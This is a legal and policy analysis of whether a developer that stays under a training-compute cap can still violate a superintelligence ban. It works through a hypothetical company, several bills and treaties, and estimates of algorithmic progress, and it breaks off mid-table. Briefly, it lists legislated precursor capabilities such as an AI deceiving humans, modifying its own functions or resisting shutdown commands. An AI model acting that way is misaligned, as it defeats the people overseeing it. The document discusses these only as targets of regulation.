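# Compute Caps Under a Superintelligence Ban: Safe Harbor, Rebuttable Presumption or Outcome Liability

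## A ban on an outcome and a limit on an input

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some legislators and researchers want to make it illegal to build one. A law can ban the outcome, so that nobody may build a system with certain abilities. It can also limit an input that developers need in large quantities, most obviously computation. If a law does both, it is unclear whether a developer who stays within the computation limit but still comes close to superintelligence has broken it.

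A *superintelligence ban* prohibits systems based on what they can do, regardless of the resources used to build them. For example, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar outlined to the United States Congress in September 2026, covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition does not depend on the model's size or training cost.

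A *compute cap* is a legal maximum on the *training compute* of a single model, meaning the number of arithmetic operations its developer uses to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The numbers are so large that people usually write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

No country had a superintelligence ban in force as of late September 2026. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before the bill was unveiled, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill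 to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The draft treaty described in *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, is also only a proposal. The awkward case is therefore still a problem for people who draft laws, and no court has had to decide it.

Compute numbers already appear in law as *scope thresholds*, which determine which systems a law covers but don't make the others lawful under other rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and requires its provider to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models above 10^26 FLOP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*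 (2024) describes such thresholds as an initial filter for closer scrutiny. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Act also gives regulators a separate way to place a model under the stricter rules, even if it falls below the compute threshold. Training a model above that threshold doesn't in itself break the AI Act, whereas training one above a cap would be an offense.

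### Why drafters want both

An outright ban is a straightforward way to try to prevent superintelligence, but it has a timing problem. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it during and after training, and they get the full picture only at the end. By then, the company may already have the system that the law was meant to prevent.

A training run's computation can be estimated before its outcome is known. In a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben and three co-authors estimate that a developer decides about three to four weeks before training starts how many chips a large run will get. They think the developer can be reasonably certain one to three weeks before the main run that the model will pass a given threshold. They add that a notice filed at this stage has limited value for judging risk, since there is no trained model to examine. Computation also leaves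 traces that outsiders can check. A cloud company that rents out chips can estimate how many operations they performed without seeing the customer's code or data.

This is why a drafter who begins with a ban tends to add a cap as well. MIRI's draft prohibits superintelligence in its first article, then starts to make that prohibition concrete with limits on large training runs. A cap alone would also be inadequate, because training methods improve. The same number of operations produces more capability each year, so a limit that Congress fixed in 2026 would allow stronger models in 2028. With both provisions in place, the cap can stop a dangerous run before it starts, and the ban can cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the cap allows. But the developer of that model may have relied on the cap in deciding that the run was legal.

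### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them by running text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token the computer first makes a forward pass, in which the model produces a prediction of what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then comes a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better, and which costs about twice as much. Two plus four makes six operations per parameter per token. Training compute is therefore approximately

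C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for these N counts only the active ones.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly the extra ones that long passages of text require, but these usually add little. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent. The formula also reproduces a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

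Now take an imaginary developer, Company D, in a country that has both a superintelligence ban and a compute cap of 10^25 FLOP. Company D plans a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and 13.3 trillion tokens of training text. Six times 10^11 times 1.33 × 10^13 is 7.98 × 10^24, or about 8 × 10^24. The run will use four-fifths of what the cap allows, and the company knows this before it switches on a single chip. (The cap is an assumption of the example. It matches the European threshold and is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft, under which Company D's run would be illegal from the start.)

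An inspector can also check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips achieved. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, has a top speed close to 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves between 20 and 60 percent of that. At 40 percent, Company D would need 3,000 of these chips for about eleven weeks. If its electricity bills and chip logs suggested 9,000 chips over the same period, something would be wrong with the declared figure.

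Neither method gives an exact count. Erben and colleagues report that the two typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two when the estimator has to guess some inputs. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but not for a company at four-fifths of a legal maximum, because an outsider who overestimated by a factor of two would put Company D at 1.6 × 10^25, well over the cap. They recommend that regulators allow a margin of error. To keep the legal question separate from the accounting, assume that Company D has good records covering every phase of training and that everyone accepts the figure of 8 × 10^24.

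Training ends, and the company runs its final tests. They show that the model can do most of Company D's own AI research.

That result matters more than an unexpected skill at tax law would, because a model that does AI research can help build a better model, which can do the same in turn. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and Casar told reporters that his bill targets it, according to Common Dreams. A statute might well list the ability as a *precursor capability*, one that the law treats as a sign that superintelligence is near. Company D has *approached* superintelligence if the law treats its model's capabilities as close to the banned ones, even if the model is mediocre at most work outside AI research and so isn't a superintelligence. A developer can also approach superintelligence by knowingly taking substantial steps toward it, whether or not the steps succeed.

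### Three answers

Whether Company D broke the law depends on how the statute treats the company's compliance with the cap. There are three main possibilities.

The statute may treat the cap as a *safe harbor*, a rule under which meeting a stated condition is a complete defense. Company D then wins by proving that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, regardless of what the final tests found.

The statute may instead create a *rebuttable presumption*, so that proof of compliance settles the question in the company's favor unless the government produces enough contrary evidence. The presumption would favor Company D, but the government would first cite the company's own test results. Whether those results are enough to rebut the presumption depends on how much proof the statute requires.

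The statute may instead impose *outcome liability*, under which a developer that respects the cap is still liable for producing the banned result or approaching it. Company D has then obeyed the cap but may still have violated the ban because of its model's abilities.

### Rules and standards

The cap and the ban also differ in when a developer can learn what they require. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis that legal scholars still use for this distinction, Kaplow (1992) separates legal commands by when their content is set. The content of a rule is set before anyone acts, while that of a standard is set afterwards, when a court or an agency judges what somebody did. A speed limit of 100 kilometers an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

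Rules typically take more work to write than standards, because somebody must decide beforehand where the line should go. Standards are harder to follow, because people have to predict how a judge will read them, and harder to apply, because the judge has to decide what the legislature left open. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to something they are thinking of doing, they are more likely to act as the law requires than they would be under a standard.

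Kaplow was writing about legal commands in general, so applying his argument to AI is an inference, but it seems to fit closely. Company D could check its plans against the cap with one multiplication. A ban on matching human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" gives it much less guidance. AI research requires programming, statistics, experimental design and writing. Judges might disagree about whether that is one domain or four, and the company would learn how a court counted them only after it had trained the model.

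A ban on an outcome can still be a rule rather than a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the precision of a legal command separately from when its details are set. If an agency published a list of tests and failing scores before anyone trained a model, the ban would be a rule, though a complicated one. Company D would then know exactly what the law forbade, but not whether its next model would be forbidden, because that depends on how training goes. Better drafting can remove uncertainty about the law, but resolving uncertainty about the model requires better forecasting. A compute cap is attractive partly because it spares the developer both kinds of uncertainty.

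The drawback of rules is that they get some cases wrong. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is overinclusive, in Kaplow's terms, because it forbids a harmless weather model that needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and underinclusive because it permits Company D's model. A standard can in principle get both cases right.

The case for a rule also depends on how many people will act under the law. A rule has to be written only once but saves work every time somebody consults it, which favors rules for common activities like driving. Training at this scale is rare: MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. On this consideration alone, the case for a rule is weaker here than it is for driving. The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens it. If a model might be catastrophic, a law whose content is settled only after the model exists comes too late to keep that model from being built.

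### Criminal, civil and administrative consequences

Saying that Company D "broke the law" can mean several things, and they don't all require the same proof. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. For serious crimes, it usually must also prove a *mental element*: what the defendant intended, knew or recklessly disregarded. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

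In a civil case, an injured person or a public authority sues, usually for money or a court order to stop the conduct. In the United States, the party suing ordinarily has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and some civil rules impose liability without fault. A regulator takes administrative measures under powers granted by statute, such as refusing a license, pausing a training run or ordering the developer to remove a capability. It can do so because the system is dangerous, without finding that anyone behaved badly.

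Company D's legal exposure differs between criminal, civil and regulatory proceedings. If nobody there expected the test results or ignored a warning, a prosecutor who has to prove knowledge or recklessness will struggle, even under a statute with no safe harbor. Nobody has an injury claim yet, because the model has never left the test servers and has injured no one. A regulator can act without proving a guilty mind or an injury if it has the authority to act on what the model can do. A legislature could therefore protect Company D's engineers from prison for a run that respected the cap and still let an agency lock the model away. The engineers' own position changes once they have the results, because if they then set the model to work on its successor, they do so knowing what it can do.

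## What current proposals say about a developer under the limit

Five published proposals bear on Company D's case: a bill in the United States Congress and four proposals from people outside government (two draft treaties and two policy plans). How each would apply to Company D is inferred here from what its text prohibits.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill as "forthcoming legislation" on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar unveiled the text on September 23, when the bill had no number yet, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It is now S. 5493 in the Senate. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

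Casar already seems to be planning for a successor to the September bill. In an interview released in November, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress, and thought some Republicans might support it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece that criticizes the September bill, describes the interview. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September text. The wording of that text therefore matters even if the bill fails, because a successor may borrow from it.

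The bill has three prohibitions that could apply to Company D: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on advanced AI, and a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

**The permanent ban.** The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence during September. Their first summary described a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. By September 23, they were describing one that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains, in a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover systems capable enough to disempower humanity.

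The newer wording helps Company D. Its model does most of the company's AI research but is mediocre at most other work, so it doesn't exceed human performance across most domains. Nothing in its test results suggests that it could disempower humanity either.

The first summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to do AI research is unusually easy to modify, because it can do much of the modifying itself. The company would answer that months of further research and another large training run aren't an easy modification. The September 23 release doesn't repeat the phrase, and without it the permanent ban probably doesn't apply to Company D.

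The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules. Roll Call reports that those rules would then require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so there must be a line between the systems that stop and those that continue.

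The sponsors' release gives no compute threshold for "advanced AI". If the threshold is 10^25 operations, the same as Company D's cap, the company's run of 8 × 10^24 operations is outside the pause, and the company may train its model without waiting for the department.

A threshold of this kind would differ from the compute cap in Company D's imaginary country. The pause ends once the department has its rules in place, but the ban on superintelligence is permanent. A company that stays under 10^25 avoids the pause, but it is hard to see why that should excuse it from a separate ban.

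Company D's main difficulty is the bill's precursor ban, which prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one precursor characteristic. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions.

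Company D's final test results nearly match the first item on that list. The company could argue that its model doesn't "automate" research because it does most of the work, not all of it. That argument might succeed if the definition included only "automate", but it also includes "greatly accelerate", and a model that does most of the work presumably speeds it up a great deal.

### Does the precursor ban apply below the pause line?

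The precursor ban is better read as applying to systems of any size, so staying under the pause line would not by itself protect Company D. As Reason describes it, the ban depends on the trait a system displays and has no minimum amount of training compute. Neither the sponsors' release nor Roll Call's report mentions a minimum.

In the release, Casar, a sponsor of the bill, says that besides banning superintelligence it "would immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", such as AI that develops new AI in place of humans. He presents this as a halt to capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train the AI.

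The bill's structure also supports reading the precursor ban to cover systems below the pause's line, though this argument is weaker. The pause already stops the development of systems above that line, so a precursor ban confined to the same systems would add less, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives each clause some effect. But even the narrower ban would have some effect, because it would cover possession and internal use, which a halt to development might not, and would continue after the pause ended.

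A size condition in the statute's definitions could protect Company D. Statutes often define a term such as "artificial intelligence system" once and use it throughout, so a size condition in that definition would also apply to the precursor ban. Without that condition, the company breaches the precursor ban even though it fully complies with the pause.

Reason's main criticism of the bill makes Company D's case look less exceptional. The bill's sponsors claimed when announcing it that current models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". The article argues that, by that description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading AI companies are developing today. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most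 of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People can argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

The sponsors could accept the first part of this criticism. They want to stop AI from developing AI, so a law that permitted any systems already doing so would fail at its purpose. But if current models already do this, a small developer can't assume that the precursor ban covers only future systems. It would apply to Company D's model, as well as much larger ones, as soon as the law took effect.

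### Intent, penalties and defenses in the bill

A developer can breach the bill without committing a crime. According to Reason, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Everybody at Company D knows that they are developing a model, so recklessness would presumably depend on whether they knew there was a serious risk that the model would be able to automate AI research.

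The answer can change during a single project. Suppose that halfway through training, an intermediate version starts solving research problems that its predecessor couldn't solve. An engineer who reads those results and lets the run continue is in a much worse position than one who had no warning, and after the final tests the company knows what the model can do.

The bill bans possession as well as development, so even a company that trained its model in complete innocence has a problem once it reads a test report showing that the model is superintelligent. A ban on development alone would cover only what the company did before it knew the result. Keeping the model off the market doesn't solve the problem, because the company still possesses it. Using the model for internal research would be a further violation, since the ban on deployment covers internal use, and investors who pay for its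 continued development risk violating the ban on funding.

The developer's most obvious option would be to delete the model, and another might be to ask the government for help. According to the sponsors' release, the new department's duties include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resistance to shutdown commands and unauthorized cyberattacks. For superintelligence, the department would supervise destruction instead. Supervised removal requires someone to hold the dangerous system until the removal is done, which is some reason to think a company that promptly reports its model wouldn't be prosecuted for having it. But the release includes no promise of immunity, and it leaves a gap before the department exists and can supervise anything.

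The maximum penalties are 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to the release, the penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, which could include a developer under the limit.

A company that sets out to build an automated AI researcher with 8 × 10^24 operations may have attempted a violation even if the resulting model can't do the job and the company never has a forbidden system. This is the second way of approaching superintelligence, by knowingly taking steps toward it.

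Circumvention is harder to define. Choosing a smaller run to stay outside the pause looks like ordinary compliance, since a compute limit is meant to get developers to train smaller models. Training two halves of one model separately, each with 8 × 10^24 operations, and then joining them looks like evasion. Company D chose a smaller run, which shouldn't count as circumvention, though a prosecutor might look closely at why it stopped at four-fifths of the limit.

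The sponsors' release and summary list prohibitions and penalties, but no defense or presumption in favor of a developer that stayed under a compute limit. The bill comes closest to outcome liability, though its criminal penalties require at least recklessness and the outcome it forbids starts well short of superintelligence. Company D's modest use of compute could still serve as evidence of its engineers' state of mind. They might say that they didn't expect a dangerous model from a run of that size, and a jury might believe them, but that would not affect whether the model was legal.

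### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by MIRI's Technical Governance Team would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban is permanent. Its compute limits are also much stricter. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, and the draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the additional training that follows the main run, for example to make a model better at following instructions or reasoning through long problems.

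Company D used eight times the permitted amount of compute, so it is in breach regardless of its test results. To see how the draft applies to a company within its limits, suppose instead that Company D trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4.4 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (4.4 × 10^12) ≈ 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP, again roughly four-fifths of the ceiling. Suppose also that this model, too, could do most of the company's AI research.

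The smaller company first has to check how it divided its computation. If it spent 6.5 × 10^23 operations on the main run and 1.5 × 10^23 on post-training, the total is below the training ceiling but post-training is over its own limit. A company that starts with a large model somebody else has trained might do no main run at all, but the post-training limit still restricts how much computation it can add.

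If the smaller company has respected both limits, the draft's other provisions become relevant. Its run is about 80 times the monitoring threshold, so inspectors would know about it. The draft also prohibits superintelligence, but the smaller model, like the original, is still mediocre at most work, so it isn't a superintelligence. Under that prohibition alone, the company has approached the banned outcome without reaching it.

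The restrictions on research come closer to addressing this problem. MIRI's draft treats them separately from the limits on training, with good reason, because a limit on operations becomes less effective as training methods improve, unless something also slows that improvement. The smaller company's model is good at improving training methods. If the restricted research includes that work, the company may comply with every compute limit and still be unable to use its model for the one thing it does well. Whether the company is in breach then depends on what it does with the model after the tests.

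A separate but related annotated draft treaty contains a "presumption of approval" in its Article IV. Despite the similar name, it seems to apply at an earlier stage than the rebuttable presumption considered for Company D's case. On its natural reading, a developer may start a training run of permitted size unless the reviewing body objects. The rebuttable presumption would apply after training, when someone has to decide whether the result was lawful.

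Approval to train a model doesn't necessarily entitle a developer to keep or use it, because the reviewers approved a plan and never saw the model. For example, the reviewing body might let the smaller company's run proceed because nothing in the plan looks alarming, and the final tests might then show that the model can automate research. A drafter who wants approval to protect the developer after training as well would have to write that in.

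### Miotti's treaty and A Narrow Path

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, published a draft treaty in 2023 that focuses almost entirely on regulating inputs. Its main provision is a worldwide compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems above a level of computation that governments agree on. Company D would be within the cap if governments set it at 10^25, but far over it if they chose 10^24.

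Under a treaty that prohibits only training above a compute ceiling, a developer below the ceiling doesn't need a safe harbor. Company D gets the same result as it would from a complete defense. However, the treaty doesn't cover a dangerous model trained below the ceiling until somebody lowers the ceiling.

Miotti's treaty and MIRI's agreement would bind the states that join them, not Company D directly. Each state would then pass a law that its companies must obey, which could be stricter than the treaty or add a defense the treaty lacks. If Company D's government promised other countries to prevent superintelligence and then gave every developer under the cap a safe harbor, the government might be in breach of the treaty even though the company had broken no national law.

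ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) would limit capabilities as well as compute. It would prohibit superintelligence, create a licensing system, and prohibit AI systems from improving AI systems. The last rule bears directly on Company D. It could forbid only using a model to improve AI systems, in which case the company complies as long as it doesn't set its model to work on a successor. But if the rule forbids building a model with that ability, the company is already in breach when training ends.

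The Sanders–Casar bill removes this ambiguity by naming the "capacity" to automate research and banning possession. *A Narrow Path* is a policy plan, so it would be unfair to expect the precision of a statute. A legislature that turned it into law would have to resolve the ambiguity, and its choice would determine whether Company D has a chance to do the right thing after learning what it has built.

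ControlAI also wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

### Keep the Future Human

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a much higher training cap of 10^27 FLOP in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Company D's run used less than 1 percent of that. The essay covers liability in more detail than the other four proposals and combines the cap with strict liability and safe harbors.

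Strict liability means a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Aguirre would apply it to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His safe harbors are for systems that clearly lack one or more of these properties, such as a capable but narrow tool. Developers of those systems would fall under the ordinary rules and pay only if they were at fault.

Company D hopes that its low training compute will be a complete defense to a ban. Aguirre's safe harbors instead depend mainly on what kind of system the developer has built, and a careless developer is still liable. Company D might qualify for them because its model is weak outside AI research. A claimant would reply that AI research itself takes a broad set of skills and that a model that can do most of it is neither narrow nor dependent on human direction.

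The dispute has no practical consequence yet because the model hasn't harmed anyone. Under Aguirre's cap, the company has done nothing unlawful and could be held liable only if the model harms someone.

### Results for Company D

The table shows Company D's position on the day it receives its final test results. The company has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that can do most of the company's AI research. The entries for the two treaties are based on the assumption that the company's country has passed each treaty's terms into national law unchanged.

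| Text | Compute limit | Capability ban | Company D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Temporary pause on advanced AI; assumed here to start at 10^25 FLOP | Superintelligence, and any system with a precursor characteristic | Probably in breach of the precursor ban; criminal guilt depends on recklessness or intent |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP for training, 10^23 for post-training; monitoring from 10^22 | Superintelligence; separate restrictions on research | In breach of the training limit |
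| Miotti's treaty (2023 version) | A worldwide ceiling for governments to agree on | Relies on the ceiling | Not in breach if the ceiling is above 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Limits within a licensing system | Superintelligence, and AI systems that improve AI systems | Undetermined; depends on whether the rule covers an ability or only its use |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP for training | Works mainly through the cap and strict liability for harm | Not in breach; possible liability if the model causes harm |

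## How much staying under the limit shows about capability

Company D stayed under its cap and still built a model that can do most of its AI research. How much protection it deserves for complying depends partly on how unusual its case is. A complete defense for compliant developers would excuse every dangerous model trained under the cap, which could be one dangerous model in twenty or half of them. A legislature therefore needs to know how well training compute predicts what a model can do, and whether the prediction will still hold a few years after the law passes.

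### The debate over compute as a proxy

The case for compute as a first filter comes mainly from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. With more training compute, a model makes smaller errors when it predicts text. Smaller errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk. The link between compute and error is the firmest, because researchers have found regular mathematical relationships between the two, known as scaling laws. Capability grows less regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, whose small versions could barely add or multiply before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The link to risk is even less regular, since risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society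 can cope with misuse. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They still defend compute as a filter. It is easy to estimate early and to check from outside, and it is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it, with the same methods, gets a weaker model. It also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the computation for a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million, which would make Company D's run cost roughly $5.6 million, so a filter at that level leaves most small firms and university researchers alone. A filter can also tolerate some mistakes. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer runs some evaluations, and the regulator can then drop any precautions that prove unnecessary.

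A cap makes much more depend on the compute figure. Heim and Koessler, writing about scope thresholds, think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, and they add that tort and criminal law "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds". Applying their view to a cap is an inference, but that view is hard to reconcile with letting 8 × 10^24 FLOP settle whether Company D is guilty. The Institute for Law & AI sees a smaller role for compute in court, as an indicator of whether a developer could have foreseen harm.

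The computer scientist Sara Hooker makes the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She points out that Aya 23 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26.

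The comparison with BLOOM is weaker than it looks because it concerns only the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. But Hooker has other evidence that better data and training techniques can replace compute, and Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken any fixed threshold. They mostly reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. That reply supports using a threshold as a filter but not as a safe harbor, because a safe harbor would protect the models that a filter misses.

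Heim and Koessler expected that if the link between compute and capability weakened, it would do so gradually. Since then, developers have introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the capabilities of the best models grew almost twice as fast after a point in spring 2024 as before it. However, their method often detects acceleration where there is none, and did so 38 percent of the time on average in simulated data. Anson Ho, who led that study, wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute (*The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends).

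By 2025, some strong models had also been trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the report that contains MIRI's draft, lists two near-frontier ones, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Company D's cap would have allowed both.

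Compute still affects capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and developers would be unlikely to spend that much if it didn't improve their models. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to approach superintelligence. But staying under a cap is weaker evidence of limited capability when a model is just below it, as Company D's is.

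### How capability rises under a fixed cap

Developers can get a better model from the same number of operations by improving their algorithms or data. Researchers express the gain as *effective compute*, the amount of training compute that older methods would need for the same capability. If new methods are six times as efficient, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The cap applies to the operations actually performed, but the model's abilities depend more closely on effective compute.

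Data may matter more than algorithms here. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web text, but they now filter it heavily and add text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute.

Capability also rises after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can raise capability as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, although fine-tuning at the time typically used only about 1 percent as many operations as the main run. Company D could therefore add 8 × 10^22 operations to a main run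 of 8 × 10^24, increasing its total by 1 percent, and get a model as capable as one that used between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 operations without those improvements.

This affects which compute a cap should count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, which was reasonable for a filter when the rest of the compute was so small. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain its provisions, also include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Some developers have since begun to use a lot of compute for post-training (Elon Musk's company xAI did so for Grok 4), so a cap that left it out would now miss a large amount of compute. Counting post-training would correct the total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning can still add far more capability than one used in the main run.

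Finally, a developer can use more computation when running the finished model, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could raise a model below a training threshold to the level of models above it. But performance tends to level off, and getting past a plateau takes substantial research. A model at the level of GPT-4, for example, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more computation.

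So Company D's model doesn't have one fixed level of capability for the tests to find. It might fail to solve a research problem in ten minutes but solve it in ten hours, and a cap on training compute doesn't distinguish between the two. A legislature could also try to cap the computation used to run a model, but Ord points out that such a limit would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that if reaching dangerous capabilities this way takes a lot of computation, it may be possible only on large clusters of chips that governments already monitor.

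### How fast the methods improve

Two recent estimates show how much the answer depends on the method. Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the amount that capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family differ in size but share their training methods, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

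The estimates of progress are very uncertain. The first two Llama families implied factors of 5 and 4, and the third implied 20. Allowing for statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. A second calculation, which followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, gave about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

On the same study's scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have improved a model with fixed compute by about 0.3. As a rough estimate, then, more than half of yearly progress would continue under a perfectly enforced cap. Two years of progress at that slower rate would roughly equal the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The range for progress at fixed compute is again wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

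MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. Aaron Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and drew a line through those points. The median line implied that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by his judgment of which lines were most informative gave a factor of about 60.

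A few unusual models can change the slope of such a line, and for one score the slope implied a factor of almost 30,000 a year. A critic commenting on the full post argued that two models that had used a lot of compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the results. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The critic conceded that point but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was a factor of 20, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

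In his later essay, Ho surveys this literature and estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older study for a range of 2 to 6. Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is the lowest of these estimates, at about 1.6 a year from algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed.

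### Two years under a cap of 10^25

The table shows what happens to Company D's cap over two years at three of these rates, which compound to 9 (3 × 3), 36 (6 × 6) and 256 (16 × 16).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over two years | Effective compute of a run at the cap, in FLOP | Cap needed to hold capability constant, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
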